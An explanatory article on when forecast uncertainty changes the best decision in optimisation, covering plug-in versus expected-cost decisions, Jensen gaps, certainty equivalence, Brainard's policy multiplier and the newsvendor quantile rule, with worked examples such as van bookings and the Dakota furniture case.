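# When forecast uncertainty changes the best decision, and when the average forecast is enough

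## Two ways to turn a forecast into a decision

Optimisation under uncertainty is the study of how to choose an action before learning some quantity that affects its cost. For example, a retailer orders stock before knowing demand, and a power company decides which plants to run a day ahead, before knowing how hard the wind will blow. The subject belongs mainly to operations research, which applies mathematics to practical decisions, and many of the forecasts it uses now come from machine learning.

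The usual approach starts with past data, such as daily sales and weather. A forecasting model uses these data, plus whatever is known today, to predict the unknown quantity. An optimisation program then searches the permitted actions for the best one given that prediction, and a person or a machine carries it out. Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, call this sequential learning and optimisation. The more common name is predict-then-optimise, and according to Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, it "remains the dominant approach in many applications".

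Some methods pass only the average forecast to the optimisation program, while others pass an approximation of all the probabilities. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) describes both. *State-of-the-Art-Survey—Stochastic Programming*, an older review, noted that decision models often replace uncertain quantities with averages or best estimates, and suggested that limited computing power may once have been the reason. Computing power is mostly no longer the obstacle, and whether using the average does any harm depends on the problem.

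### Definitions

Let x be the decision, ξ (the Greek letter xi) the unknown quantity, and f(x, ξ) the cost of decision x when the unknown quantity is ξ. A profit counts as a negative cost. The *predictive distribution* is the probabilities that a forecaster assigns to all values of ξ, given what is known at the time of the decision. Its mean is μ and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is σ. These two numbers do not fully describe the distribution, which may also lean to one side or have two peaks. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) therefore distinguishes a predictive distribution from a point forecast with an improvised error bar.

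There are then two ways to choose x:

- The *plug-in decision* minimises f(x, μ), the cost if the unknown quantity equals its mean.
- The *full-distribution decision* minimises E[f(x, ξ)], the expected cost: multiply the cost under each value of ξ by that value's probability, and add up.

The plug-in decision is based on the cost at the average value of the unknown quantity ξ, while the full-distribution decision is based on the average of the costs over all possible values of ξ. If the limits on x also depend on ξ, the full-distribution decision must account for the whole distribution there too. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) uses "plug-in" differently, to mean acting as if an estimated distribution were accurate, which is closer to the full-distribution decision here.

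Minimising expected cost suits a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares about the average result and not how widely results vary. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that such a decision-maker can act optimally using only the distribution for ξ implied by earlier observations. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that such an action is optimal only according to the forecast, which may match reality badly.

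### Three vans

A delivery depot has to book vans tonight for tomorrow. It will need one, two or three, and the forecaster puts the probabilities at 25%, 50% and 25%, so the mean is μ = 2. A van booked tonight costs $100. If the depot is short in the morning, it has to hire each missing van for $500. If it books x vans and needs ξ, the total cost in dollars is f(x, ξ) = 100x + 500 × max(ξ − x, 0).

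| Vans booked (x) | Cost if ξ = 1 (25%) | Cost if ξ = 2 (50%) | Cost if ξ = 3 (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $600 | $1,100 | $600 |
| 2 | $200 | $200 | $700 | $325 |
| 3 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

A planner who works from the mean looks only at the column for ξ = 2 and books two vans. That booking appears to cost $200, but its expected cost is $325. Booking three vans costs $300 whatever happens, so a planner who uses the full distribution books three, even though the depot will probably need fewer.

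If the morning price drops from $500 to $300 and the forecast stays the same, booking two vans costs $200, $200 or $500, which averages $275. Booking one van costs $400 on average, and booking three still costs $300. Two vans is now the best booking by either method.

Booking three vans is better than booking two only if the morning price is above $400. The third van costs $100 for certain and saves one morning hire every fourth day on average, so it is worth booking only if a quarter of the morning price exceeds $100. A narrower forecast can also make two vans the better choice. At the original $500, but with probabilities of 15%, 70% and 15%, the mean is still two, and booking two vans has an expected cost of $275, compared with $300 for three. Judging whether the plug-in decision is safe therefore requires knowing the costs as well as σ.

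At the mean, two vans beat three by $100. Uncertainty adds $125 to the cost of booking two ($325 minus $200) and nothing to the cost of booking three, so three becomes the better choice. This addition, the expected cost of a decision minus its cost at the mean, is the decision's *Jensen gap*. If morning vans cost $300, the gap for two vans shrinks to $75, which is too little to overturn the $100 lead. Uncertainty can change the best decision only if the gap differs between actions, so the mean is always enough when the rest of the distribution shifts every action's expected cost equally. *Coherence is not enough* (2026) states this condition in more technical terms.

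### A furniture company that plans for average demand

Higle and Wallace work through a larger case, adapted from a textbook, in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*. The Dakota Furniture Company must decide how much to make before it knows demand. A desk costs $42.40 to make and sells for $60, and a table costs $27.80 and sells for $40. Chairs lose money. Demand will be low (50 desks and 20 tables), medium (150 and 110) or high (250 and 250), with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Mean demand is 150 desks and 125 tables.

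The plug-in decision is to make those quantities, for a predicted profit of $4,165. But the company earns that much only if demand is high. With medium demand it earns $3,565, and with low demand it loses $6,035, so the expected profit is $865. The best plan is to make 50 desks and 110 tables, which earns $1,142 on average.

Desks are cut sharply and tables only a little because of a few cents' difference between expected revenue and cost. Each desk from the 51st to the 150th has a 70% chance of selling and brings in $42 on average, 40 cents less than it costs. Each table from the 21st to the 110th also has a 70% chance of selling and brings in $28 on average, 20 cents more than it costs. After the 110th, a table has only a 30% chance of selling and brings in $12 on average. The hundred surplus desks in the plug-in plan therefore reduce expected profit by only $40, while the fifteen surplus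 tables reduce it by $237. The difference in quantities between two plans is thus a poor guide to the difference in their expected profits.

Higle and Wallace criticize sensitivity analysis, the standard practice of re-solving a problem with altered data to see whether the solution changes. In this example it is falsely reassuring, because the solution has the same form under every demand: make as many desks and tables as will sell, and no chairs. Castelli (2021), in *Stochastic programming*, a lecture on the same example, adds that most people who see the three demands propose either using the average or solving the problem separately for each demand and somehow combining the answers. Here both proposals lead to the same plan, since the probability-weighted average of the three separate plans is again 150 desks and 125 tables. Each separate plan assumes the company already knows its demand,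 so their average still ignores the cost of making a desk that nobody buys.

### Randomness and ignorance in one distribution

A forecaster can be unsure of ξ because the world is variable, or because they don't know which description of the world is right. Researchers call the first *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic* uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can say in advance whether the toss will give heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary.

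A predictive distribution normally contains both kinds of uncertainty. The standard method is to average the candidate models' distributions for ξ, weighting each model by how credible it is given the data. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) writes this average as an integral over a model's parameters. Suppose the depot's forecaster does not know whether a new customer will keep ordering. If the orders continue, the probabilities of needing one, two or three vans are 10%, 50% and 40%. If they have stopped, the probabilities are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecaster finds both equally likely, so the average is the 25%, 50% and 25% used above. The variance (σ²) of that forecast is 0.5, of which 0.41 is day-to-day variation that would remain even if the forecaster knew the customer's plans, and 0.09 comes from not knowing them.

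For a booking that cannot wait, the split makes no difference because only the combined probabilities enter the expected cost, as Bayesian statisticians often argue. Hüllermeier and Waegeman object that a decision-maker can often postpone the choice or gather more information. The depot could ring the customer to ask whether the orders have stopped, though this would not remove the remaining variation. With morning vans at $500, it would then book three vans if the orders continue (expected cost $300) and two if they have stopped (expected cost $250). That averages $275, against $300 without the call, so the call is worth up to $25.

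The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate outside toy examples. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that each of the two names is used for several incompatible quantities. When Aldomà and colleagues trained five image classifiers and measured both kinds of uncertainty in the usual way, the two measures rose together instead of measuring separate things. They also point out that averaging over models captures disagreement among the models on the list, but not ignorance of any model missing from it. For example, neither of the depot's two cases allows for the possibility that it is about to lose a different customer.

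### Scenarios and sampling

To compute an expected cost, a program needs the distribution in a form it can sum over, usually a list of *scenarios*. Each scenario gives a value for every unknown quantity and usually has a probability attached. Dakota has three scenarios, each of which fixes the demand for desks, tables and chairs together. Listing every scenario soon becomes impossible as the number of quantities grows. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, note that d independent quantities with two possible values each produce 2^d scenarios, which is more than a billion for thirty quantities.

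*Sample average approximation* gets round this by drawing N scenarios at random from the predictive distribution, ξ₁ to ξ_N, and choosing the x that minimises the plain average

(1/N) × [f(x, ξ₁) + … + f(x, ξ_N)].

Once the draws are fixed, this is an ordinary optimisation problem with no randomness. Forecasters can also build scenarios from past data, for instance by giving more weight to past days that resemble tomorrow or by adding past forecast errors to today's forecast.

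Small samples can lead to the wrong decision. In one run by Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan, on a stock-ordering problem whose exact answer is 2.23 units, samples of 10, 30, 90 and 270 gave answers of 1.46, 1.44, 1.54 and 2.02. At the depot with $500 morning vans, ten draws will include at most one three-van day about 24% of the time, and the method will then leave out the third van. With a thousand draws, that risk is well below one in a thousand. Kleywegt and Shapiro proved in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* that, under mild conditions, the chance of choosing wrongly from a finite list of actions falls exponentially as the sample size N grows. They also constructed a problem with only three actions in which a rare, extreme outcome can make the necessary sample arbitrarily large.

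### What the examples leave open

The depot should book more than its mean forecast suggests and Dakota should make less, so uncertainty does not always mean buying extra. The direction depends on the costs. It is not yet clear whether the two decisions agreed at a morning price of $300 by coincidence, or whether there are classes of problem in which the plug-in decision is right for every forecast. The plug-in decision costs the depot $25 a night, about 8% of its best expected cost, and costs Dakota $277, about a quarter of its best expected profit. Researchers call this loss the value of the stochastic solution.

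A full distribution takes more work to produce and check than a single number, and the depot did not strictly need a distribution. If the forecaster had reported "three" instead of the correct average of two, a planner who took that number at face value would have made the right booking.

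## The condition under which the average forecast gives the right decision

At a morning price of $300, the depot's two methods agreed only because of the particular forecast. If the probabilities of needing one, two or three vans were 40%, 20% and 40%, the mean would still be two, but booking three vans would cost $300, less than the average of $320 for booking two. In some problems the two methods agree whatever the forecast, because of how the unknown quantity enters the cost.

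### Jensen gaps that do not matter

The Jensen gap takes its name from an inequality that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. A function φ is *convex* if its graph is straight or bends upwards, so that a line drawn between two points on the graph never passes below it. For any convex function,

E[φ(ξ)] ≥ φ(μ).

In words, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. For a concave function, whose graph bends downwards, the inequality is reversed. The two sides are equal if the graph is a straight line over all possible values of ξ.

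At the depot's original prices, the cost of booking two vans bends upwards at ξ = 2, which causes its $125 gap. The costs of booking one or three vans are straight lines between ξ = 1 and ξ = 3, so neither has a gap.

A curved cost does not by itself call for the full distribution. Write J(x) for the Jensen gap of decision x. Then

E[f(x, ξ)] = f(x, μ) + J(x).

If J(x) is the same for every x, the average forecast gives the best decision. Suppose the depot also pays a fuel bill of 50ξ² dollars, however many vans it booked in advance. Calculated from the mean forecast, the bill is $200, but the expected bill is $225. The $25 difference matters for the budget but doesn't affect the booking, because it adds the same amount to every option.

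Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* that the mean is enough when the gap is zero for every decision. This is a stronger requirement than the gap being the same for every decision.

### Costs that are linear in the unknown quantity

The gap is constant whenever the cost has the form

f(x, ξ) = g(x) + h(ξ) + ξ·Φ(x).

Here g(x) is a cost that depends only on the decision, h(ξ) is a cost that depends only on the unknown quantity, and Φ(x) is the amount by which the decision multiplies the unknown quantity. Taking the average over ξ gives

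E[f(x, ξ)] = g(x) + E[h(ξ)] + μ·Φ(x),

whereas the cost at the mean is g(x) + h(μ) + μ·Φ(x). The difference is E[h(ξ)] − h(μ), which does not contain x. The plug-in decision is therefore right for every distribution with mean μ, provided the averages are finite.

This proof doesn't depend on the shapes of g, h and Φ, which can curve, jump or have several low points. The decision x can be a number, a route or a list of machines to switch on. For example, a smelter that has to set its output x before it learns the electricity price ξ will pay ξ·Φ(x) for power, where Φ(x) is the energy needed. The average price is enough to choose x, however energy use varies with output. The proof does assume that the limits on x don't depend on ξ and that the decision doesn't change the probabilities of ξ. A smelter large enough to move the market price would violate the second assumption.

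The result extends to many unknown quantities, with ξ·Φ(x) standing for ξ₁Φ₁(x) + ξ₂Φ₂(x) and so on. The unknowns can be correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. A driver who wants the shortest expected journey can add up the mean times of the roads on each route. If two roads have means of 20 and 15 minutes, the route takes 35 minutes on average, whether or not they tend to jam on the same days. The sum is no longer enough if the driver has a train to catch, because the chance of missing it also depends on whether both roads jam on the same day.

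Many standard problems have this form, including shortest paths and linear programs with unknown prices. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this partly explains why predicting first and optimising afterwards is so common.

### A test using marginal cost

When a cost does not have the linear form, the mean may still give the right decision, and for smooth problems there is an exact way to check. Let x be a number that can vary continuously, and let f be smooth and convex in x for every ξ. Write f_x(x, ξ) for the marginal cost, the rate at which cost rises as x rises. Suppose the plug-in decision, x₀, lies strictly inside the permitted range. Then its marginal cost at the mean is zero:

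f_x(x₀, μ) = 0.

If it were not, a small change in x would lower the cost. The same reasoning applies to expected cost. Under mild conditions the slope of the average cost is the average of the slopes, so x₀ is also the full-distribution decision exactly when

E[f_x(x₀, ξ)] = 0.

A planner can carry out the test without first solving the full problem, by finding the plug-in decision, computing the marginal cost there under each scenario and averaging the results. If the average is positive, the planner should choose a smaller x, and if it is negative, a larger one.

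If the penalty for choosing x when the outcome is ξ is (x − ξ)⁴, it rises steeply for large misses. The plug-in decision is x₀ = μ, where the expected marginal penalty is −4E[(ξ − μ)³]. This is zero for any distribution that is symmetric around its mean, so the mean is the right choice for such forecasts despite the steep penalty. But if ξ is 0 with probability 75% and 4 with probability 25%, the mean is 1 and the expected marginal penalty there is −24, so the planner should choose a larger x. The best x is about 1.64, which lowers the expected penalty from 21 to about 13.2.

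A planner who wants to rely on the mean without examining each forecast needs the test to succeed for every distribution with mean μ. That happens only if the marginal cost at x₀ is *affine* in ξ, meaning that its graph against ξ is a straight line. The proof needs only distributions with two possible values. Write m(ξ) for f_x(x₀, ξ), and pick any value a below μ and any value b above it. The distribution on a and b has mean μ if a has probability (b − μ)/(b − a) and b has probability (μ − a)/(b − a). Setting the expected marginal cost to zero and rearranging gives

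m(a)/(a − μ) = m(b)/(b − μ).

Since a and b were arbitrary, both ratios must equal the same constant, k. Hence m(ξ) = k(ξ − μ), a straight line that crosses zero at the mean. Conversely, any such line averages to zero, because ξ − μ averages to zero.

For a single μ, marginal cost needs to be affine in ξ only at the plug-in decision for that μ. But if the mean has to work for every possible μ, and each x is the plug-in decision for some μ, then marginal cost must be affine in ξ at every x. Integrating over x then shows that the cost has the form g(x) + h(ξ) + ξ·Φ(x). For smooth problems with interior solutions, this is therefore close to the only form for which using the mean is safe in general.

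### Quadratic costs and Bregman losses

Economists met this property first in problems with quadratic costs, where they named it *certainty equivalence*. The simplest case is the squared miss, (x − ξ)². Multiplied out, it is x² + ξ² − 2xξ, which has the linear form even though it curves in both x and ξ. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) give a short proof: add and subtract the mean inside the square, and the cross term averages to zero. What remains is

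E[(x − ξ)²] = (x − μ)² + σ².

The Jensen gap is σ² for every x, so a less certain forecast makes the planner worse off but doesn't change the best decision.

Herbert Simon proved the result in 1956 for a planner who acts over several periods. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed when the planner can find the best first action by treating every uncertain element as equal to its mean. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil later described a two-step procedure in which the planner maximises as though nothing were uncertain, then replaces the random variables in the answer with their expectations. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, set out the assumptions as a quadratic objective, linear equations for how the situation evolves, and normally distributed shocks. In their formulas,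 the volatility of the shocks lowers the value of the problem by a constant but does not affect the decision rule. The single decision above requires weaker assumptions, since its proof holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

The mean can be a poor guide, however, if the cost is the distance between x and ξ rather than its square. Suppose the only permitted actions are −1 and +1, and ξ is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%. The mean of ξ is 0, which is equally far from both actions, so a planner who looks only at the mean might choose +1. That action misses by 2.96 on average, whereas −1 misses by 1. The notes, drawing on work by Witsenhausen in 1969, prove that the plug-in decision's expected cost is never more than three times the optimum when the cost is a distance of this kind, and this example comes close to that limit.

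Squared error belongs to a larger family. Suppose the decision x is itself a forecast of ξ, which someone will score once ξ is known. A *Bregman loss* is a score of the form

f(x, ξ) = φ(ξ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(ξ − x),

where φ is a convex function and φ′ its slope. On a graph, it is the height of φ at ξ above the tangent line drawn at x. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Differentiating with respect to x shows that the marginal cost is φ″(x)(x − ξ), which is a straight line in ξ and equals zero when ξ = x. The mean is therefore the best forecast under any Bregman loss.

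Leonard Savage proved the converse in 1971, showing that under mild conditions no other kind of loss makes the mean the best forecast for every distribution. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) presents the theorem and Kent Osband's method for deriving such results. The method also relies on distributions with two possible values. A function of ξ alone can be added to the loss without changing the best forecast, just as h(ξ) can be added to the cost above.

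A Bregman loss can penalize errors in one direction more than in the other. With φ(x) = −log x, the loss for forecast x and outcome ξ is ξ/x − log(ξ/x) − 1. If the outcome is 100, the loss is about 0.307 for a forecast of 50 and about 0.072 for a forecast of 150, so forecasting 50 too low is penalized more than four times as heavily as forecasting 50 too high. The mean is still the best forecast for every distribution of positive outcomes. The mean can therefore be the right forecast even when the two kinds of error are penalized unequally, but it is generally wrong under the common newsvendor cost, which charges a fixed amount for each unit of excess or shortage.

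The theorem also matters for choosing between forecasting models. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) show in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* that the Gini score, which is popular among insurers, in effect weights errors differently for each model it compares, so it can favour the wrong model when the aim is to predict the mean. They recommend Bregman losses instead.

### Corner solutions and short lists of options

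The marginal-cost test is strict because an interior solution requires the expected marginal cost to be exactly zero, so almost any change in that cost moves the best decision at least slightly. A decision at the edge of the permitted range, known as a corner solution, can remain best despite some change. For example, if x cannot fall below zero and the plug-in decision is zero, it remains the best decision as long as the expected marginal cost there is zero or more.

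A warehouse can rent extra refrigeration for $40 a pallet. Each rented space saves $100 of food if the temperature goes above 35 degrees, and nothing otherwise. The mean forecast is 30 degrees, so the plug-in decision, which treats that forecast as certain, is to rent none, because each space would lose $40. If there is a 20% chance of a day hotter than 35 degrees, each space saves $20 on average. The expected loss falls to $20, but renting none is still right. The warehouse should rent space for every pallet at risk only if the chance of such a day exceeds 40%.

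Choices from a list have the same kind of slack. With two options, the plug-in choice remains best unless its Jensen gap exceeds the other option's by more than its lead at the mean, as happened at the depot when morning vans cost $500. Linear programs behave like lists, even when their variables are continuous, because their solutions lie at corners of the permitted region. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best decision therefore stays constant over a range of predicted costs and then jumps. Small errors usually do no harm, but an error just large enough to cause a jump may change the whole plan.

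A corner solution based on the average forecast can also be badly wrong. Schutte and colleagues describe an investor who divides money each year between a bank paying 5% and shares whose return is equally likely to be anywhere from −100% to +170%. Shares return 35% on average, so a planner who assumes that figure puts everything into them. But the investor wants to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which determines growth over many years. An all-share portfolio shrinks by that measure, and the best choice is to keep about 46.5% in the bank. A planner who assumes a single return will buy only shares if it is above 5% and none if it is below, and so will miss the better mix.

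### How far the decision moves, and in which direction

For an interior solution, a short calculation gives the approximate effect of uncertainty on the decision. Expand the marginal cost at x₀ around the mean:

f_x(x₀, ξ) ≈ f_xξ·(ξ − μ) + ½f_xξξ·(ξ − μ)².

Each further subscript denotes another derivative, and all of them are evaluated at x₀ and μ. The term f_xξ is the slope of marginal cost against ξ, and f_xξξ is its curvature. On average the slope term vanishes and the curvature term becomes ½σ²f_xξξ. To bring expected marginal cost back to zero, the planner has to move x by an amount that offsets this. Marginal cost rises with x at the rate f_xx, so the shift is approximately

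−½σ² f_xξξ / f_xx.

The term f_xξ does not appear. It governs how strongly the plug-in decision responds to a change in the mean, the response that sensitivity analysis measures. A decision can be very sensitive to the forecast but need no adjustment for uncertainty. With squared-error loss, for example, x changes one for one with μ, and the shift due to uncertainty is zero. This adds to Higle and Wallace's criticism of sensitivity analysis.

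The formula is only an approximation for modest uncertainty, but its sign reflects an exact result of Rothschild and Stiglitz. One definition in *Increasing Risk* (1970) calls a random quantity more variable than another if it equals the other plus noise that averages zero whatever value the other takes. Economists call adding such noise a *mean-preserving spread*. *Increasing risk II* (1971) studies its effect on decisions. A mean-preserving spread of ξ never raises the best x if marginal cost is convex in ξ, and never lowers it if marginal cost is concave in ξ. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to marginal cost instead of cost. Spreading out ξ raises the average of a convex marginal cost, so the planner should do less.

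Any uncertain ξ is a mean-preserving spread of the certain value μ, so the plug-in decision is never too low when marginal cost is convex and never too high when it is concave. Two uncertain forecasts cannot be compared by σ alone, because one distribution can have a larger variance than the other without being a mean-preserving spread of it.

Saving for an uncertain income is the classic application. Suppose a household earns $100,000 this year and will earn either $50,000 or $150,000 next year, with equal probability. Its savings earn no interest, and it wants to maximise the sum of the logarithms of its spending in the two years. If it assumed next year's income would be the mean of $100,000, it would save nothing. If it accounted for both possible incomes, it would save about $11,200. The approximate formula gives $12,500.

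The household's extra saving depends on its marginal utility, the value of one more dollar of spending, rather than on its dislike of risk (Gollier and Kimball, 2017, *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*). With logarithmic utility, marginal utility rises ever more steeply as spending falls, so a possible bad year makes saved money more valuable. A household with quadratic utility may dislike risk just as much, but it saves nothing extra because its marginal utility is a straight line. Jensen (2016), in *Distributional Comparative Statics*, extends this kind of reasoning to problems without smooth costs.

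### Brainard's uncertain multiplier

The best-known exception to certainty equivalence comes from economic policy. A government wants to raise output by 10 units, and each unit of policy u raises it by b. The loss is the squared error, (bu − 10)². If b is known to be 1, the government should set u = 10. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) asked what the government should do when b is uncertain.

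Suppose b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected cost is then

E[(bu − 10)²] = (u − 10)² + 0.25u².

| Policy u | Squared average miss | Variance of the result | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (plug-in) | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 (optimum) | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 7.5 (approximate formula) | 6.25 | 14.06 | 20.31 |

At u = 10 the policy hits the target on average, but the result varies widely because a stronger policy magnifies any error in b. Reducing u to 8 makes the result vary less but leaves it 2 units below the target on average. In the approximate formula, f_uu is 2 and f_ubb is 40, so the shift is −½ × 0.25 × 40 / 2 = −2.5. The true shift is −2, but using the approximate one still gives an expected loss within 2% of the minimum.

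*Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* (Martin, 1999) applies the same reasoning to a central bank that sets interest rates to control inflation. If the only uncertainty is a shock added to inflation, the variance of the result does not depend on the interest rate, so the bank should respond as though there were no uncertainty. If the effect of interest rates is uncertain, the bank should multiply its plug-in response by 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its mean. Here v = 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.8 and u = 8. Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, comparing this caution to starting with a "somewhat smaller dose" of a medicine of unknown potency.

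Uncertainty about b can also call for a stronger policy. The formula assumes that errors in b are unrelated to other shocks. If output also includes a shock e with mean zero, a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of −0.8 with b, the best policy is u = 11.2, which is more than the plug-in decision. Policy tends to be more effective when the shock lowers output, so a stronger policy helps offset the shock. Martin also discusses cases that call for a more aggressive response.

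The rule "use the mean when costs are quadratic" is too loose, because Brainard's cost, b²u² − 20bu + 100, is quadratic in both u and b. The term b²u² is not linear in b, and the average of b² is 1.25 while the square of the average is 1. This term vanishes when u is zero, and a government whose target is no change should do nothing however uncertain b is. For other targets, a planner can ask the forecaster for the average of b² as well as the average of b. Minimising 1.25u² − 20u + 100 then gives exactly u = 8. The planner doesn't need the full distribution, because the cost is linear in the pair (b, b²).

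### Forecasts made in logarithms

The linear form guarantees that the mean is enough, but the forecast the planner receives may not be the mean. Forecasters often predict the logarithm of a quantity such as demand or price, to reduce the influence of large values, and then convert the mean logarithm back with the exponential function. Because the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the converted figure is below the mean whenever the quantity is uncertain. For example, if demand will be 50 or 200 with equal probability, the mean logarithm converts back to 100, while mean demand is 125.

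Suppose a machine costs $110 and earns $1 for each unit of demand. Profit is linear in demand, so the company needs only the mean to calculate expected profit. If mean demand is 125 units, the expected profit is $15 and the company should buy the machine. But if the company forecasts the logarithm of demand and converts the average back by taking its exponential, it could get 100 units and wrongly expect a $10 loss. When the logarithm of demand follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the true mean is exp(s²/2) times the converted forecast, or about 13% higher for s = 0.5 and 65% higher for s = 1. Without assuming a normal distribution, the forecaster can draw scenarios for the logarithm, convert each one to demand, and then take the average.

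The way a company grades its forecasters can have a similar effect. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error and no more than 10% used squared error. Percentage error divides by the outcome, so it penalises high forecasts heavily when the outcome is small. In a simulation of a volatile asset worth 1 on average, Gneiting compared a forecaster who reported the true mean each day with a pessimist who always said 0.05. The pessimist's percentage error was about one eighteenth of the other forecaster's. A planner who treats a forecast chosen this way as a mean will consistently plan for too little.

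### Products of correlated quantities

When a cost or payoff is the product of two unknown quantities, a planner who multiplies their means can make the wrong decision even if both means are correct. For example, a grower is equally likely to harvest 8 crates that sell for $12 each or 12 crates that sell for $8 each. The mean quantity is 10 crates and the mean price is $10, so multiplying the means gives revenue of $100. But revenue will be $96 in either case. If a buyer offers a fixed $98 for the whole harvest, the grower should accept, but a grower who expected $100 would refuse.

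The average of a product is

E[pq] = E[p]·E[q] + Cov(p, q),

where the covariance, Cov(p, q), measures how far p and q move together. Here it is −4, because a large harvest depresses the price. If high prices instead came with large harvests, revenue would be $64 or $144, averaging $104, and the grower should refuse the offer. Price and quantity have the same separate distributions in both cases, so forecasting each of them in full would not settle the matter. The grower needs to know how they go together, or simply needs a forecast of revenue.

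If p and q are independent, their covariance is zero and the two means are enough. They only need to be independent given what the forecaster knows. Cameron and colleagues give the example of a delivery company deciding where to put a depot. Rain may raise both demand and travel times, so the two are correlated across all days, but they may be independent once the forecast accounts for the weather. A forecaster who includes rain in both models could then safely supply just the two means, though it is hard to be sure that no other common cause remains.

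Cameron and colleagues tested the idea with simulated data for 20 customers and 20 possible sites, of which the company could choose one. At half the sites, a hidden factor such as weather linked travel times to demand. A conventional method predicted mean demand and mean travel time separately and then chose the site. The other method, decision-focused learning, used a neural network trained to lower the cost of the final choice. With no correlation, the two did equally well. As the correlation became more positive, the conventional method increasingly underestimated the cost of the affected sites and wrongly chose them. With negative correlation, it overestimated their cost but usually still picked the right site. Choosing by the average of demand multiplied by travel time did as well as the neural network, so in this experiment it was enough to average the right quantity.

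Cameron and colleagues prove that, in theory, there is no limit to the ratio between the cost of planning with averages and the lowest possible cost. Their proof uses pairs of quantities of which at least one is always zero, although both have positive means. For example, suppose a task costs a × b, where (a, b) is equally likely to be (0, 2) or (2, 0). The task always costs nothing, but multiplying the two means gives a cost of 1, so a planner who relies on them will pay a fee of 0.5 to avoid it. With 100 such tasks and an unavoidable cost of 1, the planner pays 51 instead of 1, and the ratio keeps growing as the number of tasks rises. Using earlier results on the *price of correlation*, the worst-case loss from treating dependent quantities as independent, Cameron and colleagues also show that for one problem of routing flow through a network, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion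 to 2^d, where d is the number of unknown quantities. For some other problems, it stays below a fixed constant.

The theorems assume that the forecaster knows every mean exactly, so none of these losses comes from inaccurate forecasting. But the theorems describe constructed worst cases, and the simulation used invented data. Cameron and colleagues looked for a real application to test but found none with public raw data. They found published systems for planning bus lines, matching taxis to passengers and routing car deliveries that multiply separately predicted quantities without accounting for common causes. How much those systems lose is unknown, and even the direction of the error may vary. Cameron and colleagues cite evidence that rain raises taxi demand during rush hour and lowers it at other times.

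## Unequal costs of guessing too high and too low

Many decisions require choosing a quantity before knowing how much will be needed. If each missing unit costs one amount and each surplus unit another, marginal cost jumps from one constant to the other where the need equals the order. Because of this jump, marginal cost is not a straight line, so the marginal-cost test does not guarantee that the mean forecast is enough. Operations researchers call this kind of decision the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning. A wind farm that must offer its output a day ahead faces a similar choice.

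### The marginal unit

Let b be the cost of each missing unit and h the cost of each surplus one. The cost of ordering x when demand turns out to be ξ is

f(x, ξ) = b × max(ξ − x, 0) + h × max(x − ξ, 0).

Suppose the seller has ordered x units and is considering one more. The extra unit saves b if demand exceeds x and wastes h if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as

b × P(ξ > x) > h × P(ξ ≤ x).

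The two probabilities add up to one, so this is the same as P(ξ ≤ x) < b/(b + h). The seller should keep adding units until the chance of covering demand reaches b/(b + h). The best order is therefore the b/(b + h) quantile of demand.

The rule explains the earlier examples. An unneeded van wastes $100, so h = 100. A missing van costs $500 in the morning instead of $100 tonight, so b = 400, and the depot should cover demand with a probability of at least 80%. Two vans cover demand only 75% of the time, so the depot books three. If morning vans cost $300, the required probability drops to 67%, and two are enough. At Dakota, a missing desk loses $17.60 of profit and a surplus one wastes $42.40, so the required probability is 29.3%. Low demand has a probability of 30%, which is already above that, so the company makes only 50 desks. For tables the required probability is 30.5%, just over 30%,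 so the company makes 110.

### What it costs to order the mean

Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, each unit short costs b = $4, and each unit left over costs h = $1. The plug-in order is 100, which would cost nothing if demand were exactly 100. But demand varies, so on some days the seller runs short and on others has stock left over. Averaged over all days, the shortage and the leftover stock are each about 12 units. The shortage costs about $48 a day and the leftover stock about $12, for a total of about $59.8.

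The 80% quantile of a normal distribution is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is about 125. Shortages then cost about $13 on average and surpluses about $29, for a total of $42.0. This is $17.8 less than the average cost of ordering the mean, and that saving is called the value of the stochastic solution.

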